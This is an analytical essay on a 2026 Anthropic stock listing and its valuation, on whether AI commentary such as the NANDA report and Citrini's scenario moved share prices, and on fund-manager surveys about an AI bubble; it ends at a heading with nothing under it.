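Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's representatives sent banks a document with a price range and number of shares on November 9, then retracted the figures in a second email. The official filing the next day gave different figures, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78.

Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both numbers. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders would sell 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. Journalists reported different totals depending on which sales they counted. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares privately at the same price, bringing the total to $107.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used their right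 to buy an extra 147 million shares. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced a final total of $119.5 billion. About $117.6 billion of that went to the company, before fees.

The shares began trading on November 19 and opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, wrote that the debut had "lifted the wider market", with the Nasdaq Composite index up more than 1% in early trading. By the close, major US indexes had fallen to seven-month lows on worries about AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17, below their opening price.

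The following Monday, AI infrastructure stocks surged because Jensen Huang had returned to run Nvidia, while Anthropic's shares fell. In the headline of *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (2026), Moadel asked whether they were headed for $75 or even $50. They dropped to $73.85 that week, below the offer price, then recovered to close at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Nine days after his first article, Moadel asked in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026) whether the shares would ever touch $100 again. On December 3 they stood at $119.68, after a record high of $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

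Anthropic's share price rose by two-thirds, from a low of $73.85 to a high of $123.18, although the company published no new accounts in between. Investors may have learned other things in those days, but some of the movement probably reflects how hard the company is to value and how few of its shares were for sale. The public offering covered only about 8% of them.

### How $2 trillion became $1.3 trillion

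Journalists used two different share counts to calculate Anthropic's valuations of $2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. The second valuation is 35% lower than the first, but the share price fell only 13%, from $111.50 to $97.17. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 17.9 billion shares for the first and 13.4 billion for the second.

The lower count covers shares that exist, which Anthropic's November 10 filing put at 13,086,672,593 after the listing. Anthropic later added only about 300 million by enlarging the offering and selling the banks their extra shares. The higher, "fully diluted" count also includes shares the company may have to issue later. Many employees hold options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, or stock units, which turn into shares if they stay long enough.

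| Date | Share price | Value with 13.1 billion shares | Value with 18 billion shares | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 10, middle of the range | $74 | $0.97 trillion | $1.33 trillion | about $1.3 trillion |
| November 18, offer price | $83 | $1.09 trillion | $1.49 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | $1.46 trillion | $2.01 trillion | more than $2 trillion |
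| November 19, close | $97.17 | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| December 3 | $119.68 | $1.57 trillion | $2.15 trillion | |

The first reported value comes from ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026), and the second from Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The opening figure comes from Constantin, and the closing figure from Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). The shares closed 31% above the middle of the $70 to $78 range, but anyone who compared ABC News' headline valuation with Bhuiyan's would have concluded that Anthropic's value hadn't changed in nine days.

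Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, found that headlines published within hours of the November 10 filing gave valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, all based on the same price range. Market-data pages can also be confusing. On the first day, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion beside a count of 7.58 billion shares, which would be worth only about $740 billion. The share count may cover only one class of shares.

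Part of the higher count is still unexplained. Bot Mutiny added up the options and stock units in the filing's summary and reached 15.9 billion shares, about 2 billion short of the number the press valuations imply. Singh mentions "other securities" that could become shares, which may account for the difference.

Both share counts are valid, but they suit different purposes. The lower one is usual for companies already on the stock market, so it is the right one for comparing Anthropic with a company like Microsoft. The higher one is usual for private funding rounds and is closer to what should matter to a long-term buyer, because future shares will divide the same profits among more owners. It slightly overstates the company's value, since employees have to pay the company to use their options. Switching between the two counts partway through the day is a mistake.

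### What the price assumes

Investors buy shares for the profits they may eventually bring, so they often compare a company's price with its yearly profit. Paying $25 for each dollar of yearly profit is fairly ordinary for a large, successful company. At that ratio, Anthropic would need to earn $52 billion a year to be worth $1.3 trillion, and $70 billion a year to be worth $1.75 trillion, its fully diluted valuation at the close.

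Anthropic's current profits are far below that. In the third quarter, it kept 11% of its $16.8 billion in revenue as adjusted operating profit, which is about $1.8 billion, or $7.4 billion a year. At the close on November 19, the shares cost roughly 175 times that yearly figure, which is a generous measure because profit after tax and share-based pay would be lower.

The price can still be reasonable if the company grows enough. If Anthropic could keep a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would earn $52 billion on revenue of $208 billion, about three times its third-quarter pace. If it kept only 11%, it would need revenue of $473 billion, about seven times that pace, to earn the same profit. A buyer who wants to earn 10% a year and sell in five years at 25 times profit needs the company to be worth $2.1 trillion by then and to earn about $84 billion. If Anthropic issued new shares in the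 meantime, the target would be higher.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) made a fuller version of this calculation for the $2 trillion price that people expected in October. It assumed that after 2027 Anthropic's revenue would grow as fast as that of Google's parent company did in its best decade from a similar size. If revenue in 2027 was about $82 billion, which would continue the third quarter's slowdown, buyers would earn between 2.2% and 4.5% a year over ten years, less than the roughly 5% they could get from US government bonds. If it was about $193 billion, they would earn between 11.4% and 13.9% a year. The two cases differ only in 2027 revenue, which is not yet known. By December 3 the fully diluted valuation was back above $2 trillion, so buyers again faced a similar bet.

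The finance professor Ludovic Phalippou objects to the entire exercise. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he says he can't tell what the AI industry will look like in five years and doubts that anyone else can. A small change in the assumed long-run growth rate can move a valuation from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. He is right that the models can't find Anthropic's true value, but we can still run them in reverse, as here, to find out what someone must believe to pay a given price, which doesn't require a forecast.

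Professional estimates of Anthropic's value depend heavily on what analysts believe about its future. In October the research firm New Constructs said the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, according to Constantin. That was barely more than the cash Anthropic already had, so the estimate gives almost no value to the fastest-growing business in the industry, which would make sense only if its spending commitments turned out to be a disaster. The broker Needham set a price target of $150 a share, or $2.7 trillion for all 18 billion shares. At 25 times profit, Anthropic would have to earn about $108 billion a year to be worth that much.

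Dina reported that five analysts had rated the stock a buy by the first morning, with an average target of about $116. They worked for firms that weren't selling the shares, which removes one conflict of interest, though analysts generally recommend buying far more often than selling. Two weeks later the price was already above their average target, so by their estimates the shares had become a little expensive.

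Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, came closest to holding both views. He first described Anthropic as a company that writes dreadful marketing copy and says it will cure cancer, then as the fastest-growing company ever, with more than $100 billion in cash. He concluded that the filing showed a remarkable business and also how much had to go right to justify the price.

### Who gained, and who took the risk

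Scherer mainly argues that the listing moved risk from Silicon Valley and Wall Street to ordinary people. He wrote that a successful sale might restore confidence in AI stocks for a while without fixing the weaknesses of Anthropic or the industry, leaving the public more exposed to a later crash. Senator Elizabeth Warren had also warned Dario Amodei in October that the listing could bring risk into the financial system.

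The sale gives this argument only limited support. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares for about $2 billion, or about 2% of the public offering. Nearly all the rest of the money went to Anthropic, so early investors weren't using the offering to sell off their stakes. The company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Those shares would be worth at most about $19 billion.

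Scherer's argument gets stronger with time, because pension savers and index funds will own more of the company as insiders sell their shares. Dina reported that employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day. Insiders can sell more when their agreements not to sell, called lock-ups, expire. The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) had already raised the concern in October that AI companies would bring more stock to market than investors wanted. The recovery to nearly $120 shows that buyers could absorb the first batch, but most of the supply is still to come.

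The insiders still made large gains on paper. Amazon owned nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, according to Dina, and those stakes were worth roughly $190 billion and $180 billion at the first day's close.

The people who received shares at $83 also did well. If Anthropic had sold the public offering at the closing price, it would have raised about $16 billion more, and that money went instead to the buyers the banks had chosen. Individuals who had to wait for trading to begin did worse. Someone who bought at the opening had lost 13% by the end of the day and 34% at the following week's low, but was 7% ahead by December 3 if they held on. So ordinary investors were treated worse than insiders, but so far not in the way Scherer predicted.

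### Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

Anthropic's leaders have long said that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna consider these warnings part of the sales pitch. The listing was a good test of that view because a company trying to sell more than $100 billion in shares has a strong incentive to use its best sales material.

Anthropic mostly left catastrophe out of its pitch to investors. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions the risk to human survival only briefly and mostly treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* that Amodei was promising investors an "age of miracles" while the banks were collecting orders. If fear of AI persuades investors to buy, Anthropic passed up its best chance to use that fear.

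A less direct version of the accusation does fit the evidence. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe fear self-improving AI most, and Anthropic's business plan centers on it. Investors who believe AI will improve itself have a reason to buy the shares, whether or not anyone mentions extinction. Anthropic's earlier warnings may also have helped persuade people that such AI was possible, though the prospectus can't show whether they did.

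Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic warned too little. He accuses it of playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. He worries a great deal about AI killing everyone, and would probably consider any prospectus too mild if banks could use it to sell shares. But if Anthropic's leaders believe what they have said in public about the danger, investors might reasonably have expected more than a brief mention. A warning in a prospectus isn't good evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship, though, because shareholders can sue over the document.

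Some scientists think Anthropic's reputation for caution is misleading advertising. The day before trading began, a group of them signed a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company", Constantin reported. The cover of the prospectus describes Anthropic's unusual structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Investors need to be told about the structure because it could cost them money, but this description also advertises the company.

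Amodei wrote in 2024 that it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting one's own investments, and gave this as a reason for talking less about AI's benefits than its risks. The critic Virginia Heffernan (2026) wrote in *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* that he was now talking his book. She is right about the change, but it undermines the idea that his warnings had been the sales pitch all along, because he talked about the benefits when he needed to sell shares.

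## Can commentary move prices and beliefs by itself?

Commentary can move share prices without adding any facts, although the best studies find that its usual effect is small. The best-known examples in AI are a report from the summer of 2025 and two essays from February 2026. Writers linked all three to falling share prices, but other news came out at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the texts contributed.

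### The 95% figure

MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) reported that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion on it. NANDA, whose researchers are connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, according to PPC Land.

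The 95% figure comes from a much narrower finding about custom AI tools built for a particular task. Sixty percent of organizations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. The other 95% therefore includes the 40% that had never evaluated one and another 40% that had evaluated one without trying it. These organizations got no return because they hadn't used a tool, not because one had failed. Among organizations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded.

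The figure also leaves out general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of organizations had deployed. NANDA's researchers thought these mostly helped individuals without affecting profits. They also found that workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, which Fortune (2025) called a "shadow AI economy".

The researchers counted a custom tool as successful if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. They relied on interviews rather than company accounts. Interviewees can miss a real gain, and one procurement executive told the researchers how hard it was to put a number on a tool that made the team faster.

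The sample was also small. If the 5% is a share of all 52 organizations, it represents two or three of them. Even in a random sample, which this wasn't, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 16%.

Tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. These rates are hard to reconcile with the first result. The overall rate should fall between them, but the rate for pilots was 25%. "Deployment" and "success" probably mean different things here. The researchers admitted that definitions varied between organizations and called their figures only "directionally accurate".

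NANDA had a stake in the report's diagnosis. Its researchers blamed the failures on tools that don't remember or learn, and recommended AI agents connected by shared protocols, including NANDA's own. They were making a case for buying a more advanced kind of AI, even though some people cite the report as proof that AI doesn't work. Sukhareva, who writes the newsletter AI Realist, argued that they had framed the report to support NANDA's agenda, though she considered the method sound "but with significant limitations".

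As the number spread, it lost most of its context. Mind the Product's *Why most AI products fail* (2025) stated that 95% of generative AI *pilots* had no business impact. The mistake is understandable, since NANDA's own summary switches between organizations and pilots. On August 19, 2025, the Nasdaq Composite fell by nearly 1.5% and the software company Palantir by more than 9%, and several news outlets pointed to NANDA's report. But Sam Altman had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and traders were also waiting for a speech by the Federal Reserve chair.

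### Shumer's warning

Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant, published an essay on the social network X in early February 2026. He compared the moment to February 2020, when Covid was about to reach an unprepared American public, and urged office workers to fear for their jobs. The essay had 85 million views by the end of the month, according to *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

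Shumer's evidence included his own work as a programmer, in which he could describe an app in a few sentences and AI would build it. He expected other office workers to have the same experience soon. That generalization is the weak step in his argument, because programs are easy to test automatically, while the work in many of the jobs he had in mind is not, which puts it on the other side of Kapoor and colleagues' "growing chasm".

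Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, criticized Shumer but agreed that AI could complete complex tasks at record speed. They objected mainly to his Covid comparison, which they thought would make people panic and push lawmakers to restrict AI. They also saw a contradiction between his complaint that a few people were shaping the future and his account of tools that anyone could use. The two claims are largely compatible, since millions of people can use a product that a handful of companies control. Chilson and Frazier have their own policy aims, including laws that would limit government restrictions on AI.

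Readers have reason to check Shumer's claims. He has a financial interest in people believing that AI is powerful, and in September 2024 he announced a model, Reflection 70B, with test scores that outsiders couldn't reproduce. He apologized for getting ahead of himself. We can't judge from this whether his forecast about office work is right.

The 85 million views don't measure how many people he persuaded, because X can count the same person more than once and counts people who scroll past without reading. Some investors were worried that month, though. On February 12 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). Citrini's essay came out ten days later and was followed by a smaller fall.

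### Citrini's scenario

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm run by James van Geelen, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) on Sunday, February 22. The essay takes the form of a memo written in June 2028, and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Van Geelen gave the scenario a probability of only 10% to 15%, according to a summary of the *Odd Lots* podcast episode *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026).

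In the story, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The downturn starts because AI works well enough for companies to write their own software with it. By doing so, or threatening to, they force their software suppliers to cut prices. The suppliers lay off staff and spend the savings on more AI. Laid-off office workers buy less, so other companies lose sales and cut jobs too.

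AI agents then begin to shop on people's behalf. They ruin DoorDash's business by comparing every delivery app, and hurt Mastercard and American Express by avoiding card fees. Finally, the damage spreads through debt, as software companies such as Zendesk default on loans that life insurers helped to fund and homeowners who used to be well paid struggle to keep up with their mortgages.

NANDA's report and Citrini's essay gave investors opposite reasons to worry. The report suggested that companies were wasting their money on AI, while the essay suggested that AI would work so well that it would destroy the incomes of those companies' customers.

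Economists mostly attacked the claim that AI could raise production and still shrink total spending. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, accepted that AI might ruin some businesses, but pointed out that large productivity gains would lower prices and leave other people with more to spend. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes a similar argument by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities.

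Suppose a company replaces a worker paid $100,000 with AI that costs $20,000. The worker loses $100,000 in income, but the AI supplier gains $20,000, and the other $80,000 goes to customers through lower prices or to shareholders through higher profits. Total spending falls only to the extent that the recipients spend less of the money than the worker did. Rich shareholders often save more, so Citrini's worry has some basis, but spending would fall by much less than $100,000. The essay's joke that machines spend nothing on themselves leaves out the people who own them.

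Flight also cited an 11% rise in job advertisements for software engineers over a year. This is weak evidence against Citrini's crisis, because the figure describes early 2026 and the crisis comes later. He also argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would take enormous computing power, and that its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks.

The best remaining argument for the scenario is about debt. Krugman conceded that AI could cause a recession if the people and companies it hurt owed a lot of money, but said there was no evidence that they did. Much of Citrini's essay is about such debts, including the $13 trillion mortgage market. But Citrini had to invent the defaults, and Krugman gave no figures for what those people and companies owed, so the exchange didn't settle whether their debts were large enough to cause a recession.

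Workers could also miss out on the gains from AI for a long time without any financial crash. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to early industrial Britain, where production per person grew while wages stagnated. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* copied Citrini's format and started from the same premise, but ended happily.

### The falls of February 23

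On the Monday after Citrini published its essay, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 1.7%, or 822 points. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the essay the "primary reason" for the drop. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that self-published fiction may have partly caused it. The Associated Press report, Choe's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), didn't mention Citrini and began with President Trump's weekend decision to raise a planned tariff on imports from 10% to 15%.

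Several companies also had news of their own:

| Company | Fall on February 23 | Role in Citrini's essay | Another likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | None | Anthropic's announcement about COBOL |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | None | Anthropic's new security tool |
| KKR | 8.9% | Suffers when loans to software companies go bad | Another lender, Blue Owl, had limited withdrawals |
| American Express | 7.2% | Loses card fees and well-paid customers | Nothing as specific |
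| United Airlines | 5.2% | None | A snowstorm |

The figures for IBM and KKR come from *Stock Market Update*, the one for American Express from Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026), and the others from Choe.

IBM's shares had their steepest one-day fall since October 2000 on a Monday, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). That same day, Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) promoted the programming tool Claude Code as a way to update COBOL systems in months instead of years. COBOL is an old programming language that banks and governments still run on IBM's mainframes.

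The Dow is based on the sum of its members' share prices, and at the time a $1 change in any one of them moved the index by about six points. IBM, which Citrini never mentioned, fell $33.78, so it accounted for roughly 200 points, or about a quarter, of the Dow's 822-point drop.

The COBOL announcement wasn't much of a surprise either. Fortune (2026) pointed out that IBM already sold AI tools for the same purpose, and VentureBeat reported that Amazon and Google had offered them for years. A Gartner analyst told VentureBeat that the problem was "technically solved" and the obstacle was cost. Investors may have had some reason to take a strong new competitor seriously, but a 13% fall looks large for one blog post. IBM's loss may show better than the Citrini case that a text can move a price with little new information.

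Tariffs don't explain the day well. They should have hurt retailers and Apple, which sell many imported goods, but DePorre listed both among the day's safe havens. The analyst Adam Crisafulli also considered AI the main reason for the morning's losses, according to CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors*. This is decent evidence that fear of AI drove much of the selling, but weaker evidence that Citrini caused it, because investors had already spent weeks selling stocks that AI seemed likely to hurt.

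The timing doesn't show whether the tariff increase or the essay moved the market. Both were public before trading opened on Monday, yet the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and briefly rose. Around midday, Sosnick (2026) wrote in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that the immediate cause was "said to be" Citrini's report, and admitted he had been unable to read it. Commentators can turn an explanation into the consensus within hours by repeating one another.

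American Express is the most convincing evidence that the essay had an effect. Citrini had described it as the hardest hit of the card companies, and it fell seven times as much as the market without comparable news of its own. The essay probably lowered a few share prices that day, but nobody knows how much it contributed to the fall in the whole market.

### Why a fall on the same day doesn't prove cause

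Economists usually investigate such claims with an event study. They estimate how much a share would normally move given the market's move that day, then subtract that from its actual move. If American Express usually fell 1.2% when the market fell 1%, it should have lost 1.2% on February 23. It lost 7.2%, so the other six percentage points are its "abnormal return".

According to the textbook chapter *Event Studies*, an abnormal return measures an event's effect only if no other relevant news arrived in the same period and the estimate of normal returns is right. The first condition clearly fails on February 23. The second is doubtful, because *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that the usual models give biased estimates, especially when markets are volatile.

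Comparing the companies in Citrini's essay with those it left out would not isolate the essay's effect, because Citrini picked companies that looked vulnerable to AI. Any scare about AI would have hurt them more than others, even without the essay. The standard method, which subtracts the market's movement, can also understate an effect. If the essay lowered the entire market by half a percent, the subtraction would remove that part of its effect.

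It may be impossible to assign each part of a price fall to a single cause. Suppose IBM would have lost 5% on the COBOL news in a calm week, but lost 13% because Citrini had frightened investors the day before. The extra eight points needed both texts, so there is no single correct way to split them. Van Geelen gave a similar account, telling Oninvest that investors were already worried about AI and that the essay brought their anxiety to a climax. He also said that Citrini hadn't bet against DoorDash, American Express or ServiceNow, another company in the story, which removes one obvious motive for frightening people.

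Investors didn't have to believe the story for it to affect prices. In the scenario, the S&P 500 ends up about 28% below its level just before the essay came out. Someone who became four percentage points more confident in that outcome would have reason to pay about 1% less for shares. Investors may also sell because they expect others to. Lichtenberg reported that Claudio Irigoyen of Bank of America compared the selling to a bank run that starts with a false rumor. A depositor who knows the rumor is false may still be wise to withdraw before everyone else does.

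### Better evidence from the dot-com years

*The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble* (Bhattacharya, Galpin, Ray and Yu, 2009) studies the internet boom of the late 1990s using 171,488 news items about 458 internet companies that had recently gone public and 458 similar companies in other industries. It classifies each item as good, neutral or bad. Internet companies got more coverage than the others, and its tone was more positive while their shares were rising and more negative while they were falling.

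But news coverage accounted for very little of the boom. From January 1997 to the market's peak in March 2000, internet shares gained 1,646 percentage points more than the others. Differences in coverage explained only 2.9% of that gap, or about 48 points. This is good evidence against the idea that journalists created the bubble by praising particular companies. It doesn't rule out a broader influence, because a general belief that the internet would change everything could raise the price of every internet share without appearing in articles about individual companies.

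Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, found a far larger effect from something as simple as a name change. They studied 95 companies that switched to internet-style names, such as ones ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares rose about 74% more than expected. Companies with little internet business gained about as much as real internet companies, and the gains didn't quickly disappear.

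A new name can hint at a new strategy, and managers choose when to announce it, so this wasn't a true experiment. Still, it is hard to believe that a company with hardly any internet business really became worth 74% more by changing its name. After the crash, Rau, Cooper and colleagues found that companies' shares gained when they *removed* ".com" from their names, so the label's value depended on what investors already felt about the internet.

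Old news can also have a large effect. Huberman and Regev (2001) studied the biotechnology company EntreMed in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*. On a Sunday in May 1998, *The New York Times* reported a possible cancer treatment on its front page, and EntreMed's shares rose from about $12 on Friday to about $52 at Monday's close. The journal *Nature* had published the finding more than five months earlier, and the *Times* had covered it then. The shares stayed above $30 in the following weeks. IBM's fall resembles this case, except that COBOL tools had improved since the earlier announcements, while EntreMed's results hadn't changed.

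The clearest causal evidence is about trading rather than prices. *The Causal Impact of Media in Financial Markets* (Engelberg and Parsons, 2011) compared how investors in different American cities reacted to the same company's earnings. Investors traded more where the local newspaper covered the earnings, but this link disappeared when extreme weather was likely to have disrupted newspaper deliveries. Because the weather is unrelated to a company's earnings, this is a fair way to separate the effect of reading a story from the effect of the facts in it.

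These studies suggest that commentary about AI has the most effect when investors are already excited or afraid. Small companies are probably more exposed than large ones, since a few buyers can move the price of a thinly traded share. In December 2017 the drinks maker Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares nearly tripled in a day. American Express and IBM have far more shareholders and analysts, so the dot-com results are a poor guide to how much an essay could move their share prices. Essays also reach investors much faster now than newspapers did in 1998.

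### What newer studies add

*Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* (2026) examines the months around the market shock of 2020. It allows for influence in both directions, because a falling share price also attracts gloomy coverage. It finds no strong effect across the market, and news and returns predict each other only for particular companies.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks, published between 2016 and 2025, into topics and tests whether companies whose share prices move with coverage of a topic earn different average returns. At least one topic, related to regulation and the information environment, seems to matter to investors. The paper's category for jobs, inequality and environmental damage may combine stories with opposite effects, such as layoffs that hurt one company's sales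 and cut another's costs. Even where investors care about a risk that newspapers cover, the study doesn't show that the articles made them care.

Prices can also drive coverage. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) studies Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. After a market's odds jumped by at least five percentage points, news articles in the next three days were about a third more likely than usual to cite those odds. The pattern may not hold for technology, since reporters already cover product announcements directly. But the finding shows how a price movement can generate coverage that readers may then take as independent evidence that the movement was justified.

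### Does financial news change public trust?

Much less is known about how commentary affects trust than about how it affects prices. News can change what people say about public affairs. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017), 48 mostly small American news outlets let the researchers choose at random when to publish groups of stories on subjects such as immigration and climate. Discussion of those subjects on Twitter rose, and the balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' position. The random timing makes this strong evidence that the stories caused the changes, but people who post on Twitter aren't typical of the public, and the stories weren't about companies' finances.

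Banking is a closer comparison. For *When Does the General Public Lose Trust in Banks?*, Jansen, Mosch and van der Cruijsen (2015) asked Dutch households about their trust in banks. In their answers, large executive bonuses damaged trust the most, but negative media reports and falling share prices also mattered. People don't always know what changes their minds, though. They also keep their savings in banks, so bad news about a bank threatens them more directly than bad news about OpenAI.

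American polls on AI don't show a clear effect from any of the three texts. Pew found that confidence in AI companies was no lower after NANDA's report than before it, but its question was about responsible conduct, not returns on investment. Fear of job losses rose in Quinnipiac's polls over the period in which Shumer's and Citrini's essays appeared, but many stories about layoffs and better AI tools came out in the same months, so the essays' effect can't be separated from theirs.

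Pew finished interviewing on the day the market fell. Annenberg's first survey of 2026 was still under way, so some people answered before Citrini's essay and others afterward. With the interview dates, a researcher could compare the two groups' views on AI and jobs. The comparison would have to adjust for age, education and politics, because people who answer surveys late tend to differ from those who answer right away. Even then, any difference could reflect other events that month.

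## Do investors think AI is a bubble, and can one be measured?

Professional investors are divided on whether AI is a bubble, and many of those who believe it is one still own AI shares. A statistical test published in 2026 found bubble-like price rises at several chipmakers and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not in the Nasdaq index. Such tests can detect unusually fast price rises, but they can't show whether a price is too high, because that depends on future profits.

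### Bank of America's survey

Every month Bank of America asks fund managers to name the biggest "tail risk" for markets, meaning an unlikely event that would do severe damage. In November 2026, 34% named an AI bubble, up from 23% in October, according to Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026). It was the most common answer. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) points out that the survey records opinions and doesn't establish that a bubble exists.

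The share of managers who name an AI bubble as a tail risk depends on what else worries them, so the 34% figure doesn't show that 34% believe there is one. In April 2026, only 5% chose an AI bubble, while 44% chose geopolitical conflict. By June, 卜's *高处不胜寒？* reports, the share choosing conflict had fallen to 12% and the share choosing an AI bubble had risen to 28%. A manager who is certain that AI shares are in a bubble might not call it a tail risk, because a tail risk is an unlikely event.

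Bank of America has sometimes asked more directly whether AI stocks are in a bubble. In September 2025, 41% said yes and 48% said no. A month later, 54% said yes and 38% said no (Baxter, *AI fears fail to dent fund manager optimism*, 2025). By January 2026, 55% said no (InvestorDaily, *Bulls march on in the new year*). The more common answer changed twice in four months, so the answers probably reflect market mood as much as careful estimates of value. In October 2026 the bank instead asked about 2027, and 45% expected an AI bubble that year while 42% didn't (金融界, *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”*, 2026).

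The table shows how answers to the tail-risk question have changed. The November 2025 figures come from Lichtenberg's *For the first time in 20 years* (2025). The July to September 2026 figures come from Cyprus Mail's *Fund managers turn optimistic as recession fears ease* (2026), 许's *美银全球基金经理调查：债市失控已升至第二大尾部风险* and 卜's *美银基金经理调查：“债券收益率无序上升”取代“AI泡沫”*. Longport, Webull (2025) and Kalinic's *The Stock Market Is In 'Hyper-Bull' Mode* (2026) give the sample sizes for October, December and January.

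| Survey | Named an AI bubble as the top tail risk | Managers | Assets they managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 11% | | |
| October 2025 | 33% | 166 | $400 billion |
| November 2025 | 45% | 202 | $550 billion |
| December 2025 | most common answer | 203 | $569 billion |
| January 2026 | behind geopolitical conflict | 196 | $575 billion |
| April 2026 | 5% | | |
| June 2026 | 28% | | $465 billion |
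| July 2026 | 45% | | |
| August 2026 | 32% | 203 | $581 billion |
| September 2026 | 28% | 190 | $512 billion |
| October 2026 | 23% | 161 | $453 billion |
| November 2026 | 34% | 169 | $461 billion |

The samples are so small that, if the managers were chosen at random, chance alone could move the figure by up to about ten points from one month to the next. The 11-point rise in November is only slightly larger than that. The managers also control very little of the market. Their $461 billion is about an eighth of Alphabet's market value in March 2026.

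November's change in what managers own is harder to attribute to chance. A manager is "overweight" in technology when they hold more technology stock than their benchmark, usually a stock index, against which clients judge the fund. Bank of America subtracts the share of managers who hold less than the benchmark from the share who hold more. If 45% held more and 33% held less, for example, the net figure would be 12%. In November it fell from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly drop since June 2006, according to John (2026), in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) warns against misreading these figures as technology's share of managers' portfolios. October's 37% had been the highest since August 2020, so managers went from unusually keen on technology to mildly keen.

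Their main worry was capital spending. In November, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler, such as Amazon or Microsoft, to announce a cut within six months, up from 30% in October. A record 38% thought companies were investing too much. Only 16% wanted them to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Коммерсантъ adds that 42% wanted companies to strengthen their balance sheets instead and 33% wanted them to pay more to shareholders.

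A spending cut would hurt some AI shares more than others. Microsoft or Amazon would have more cash, at least for a while, but Nvidia and other chipmakers would lose orders.

### Why managers own what they call a bubble

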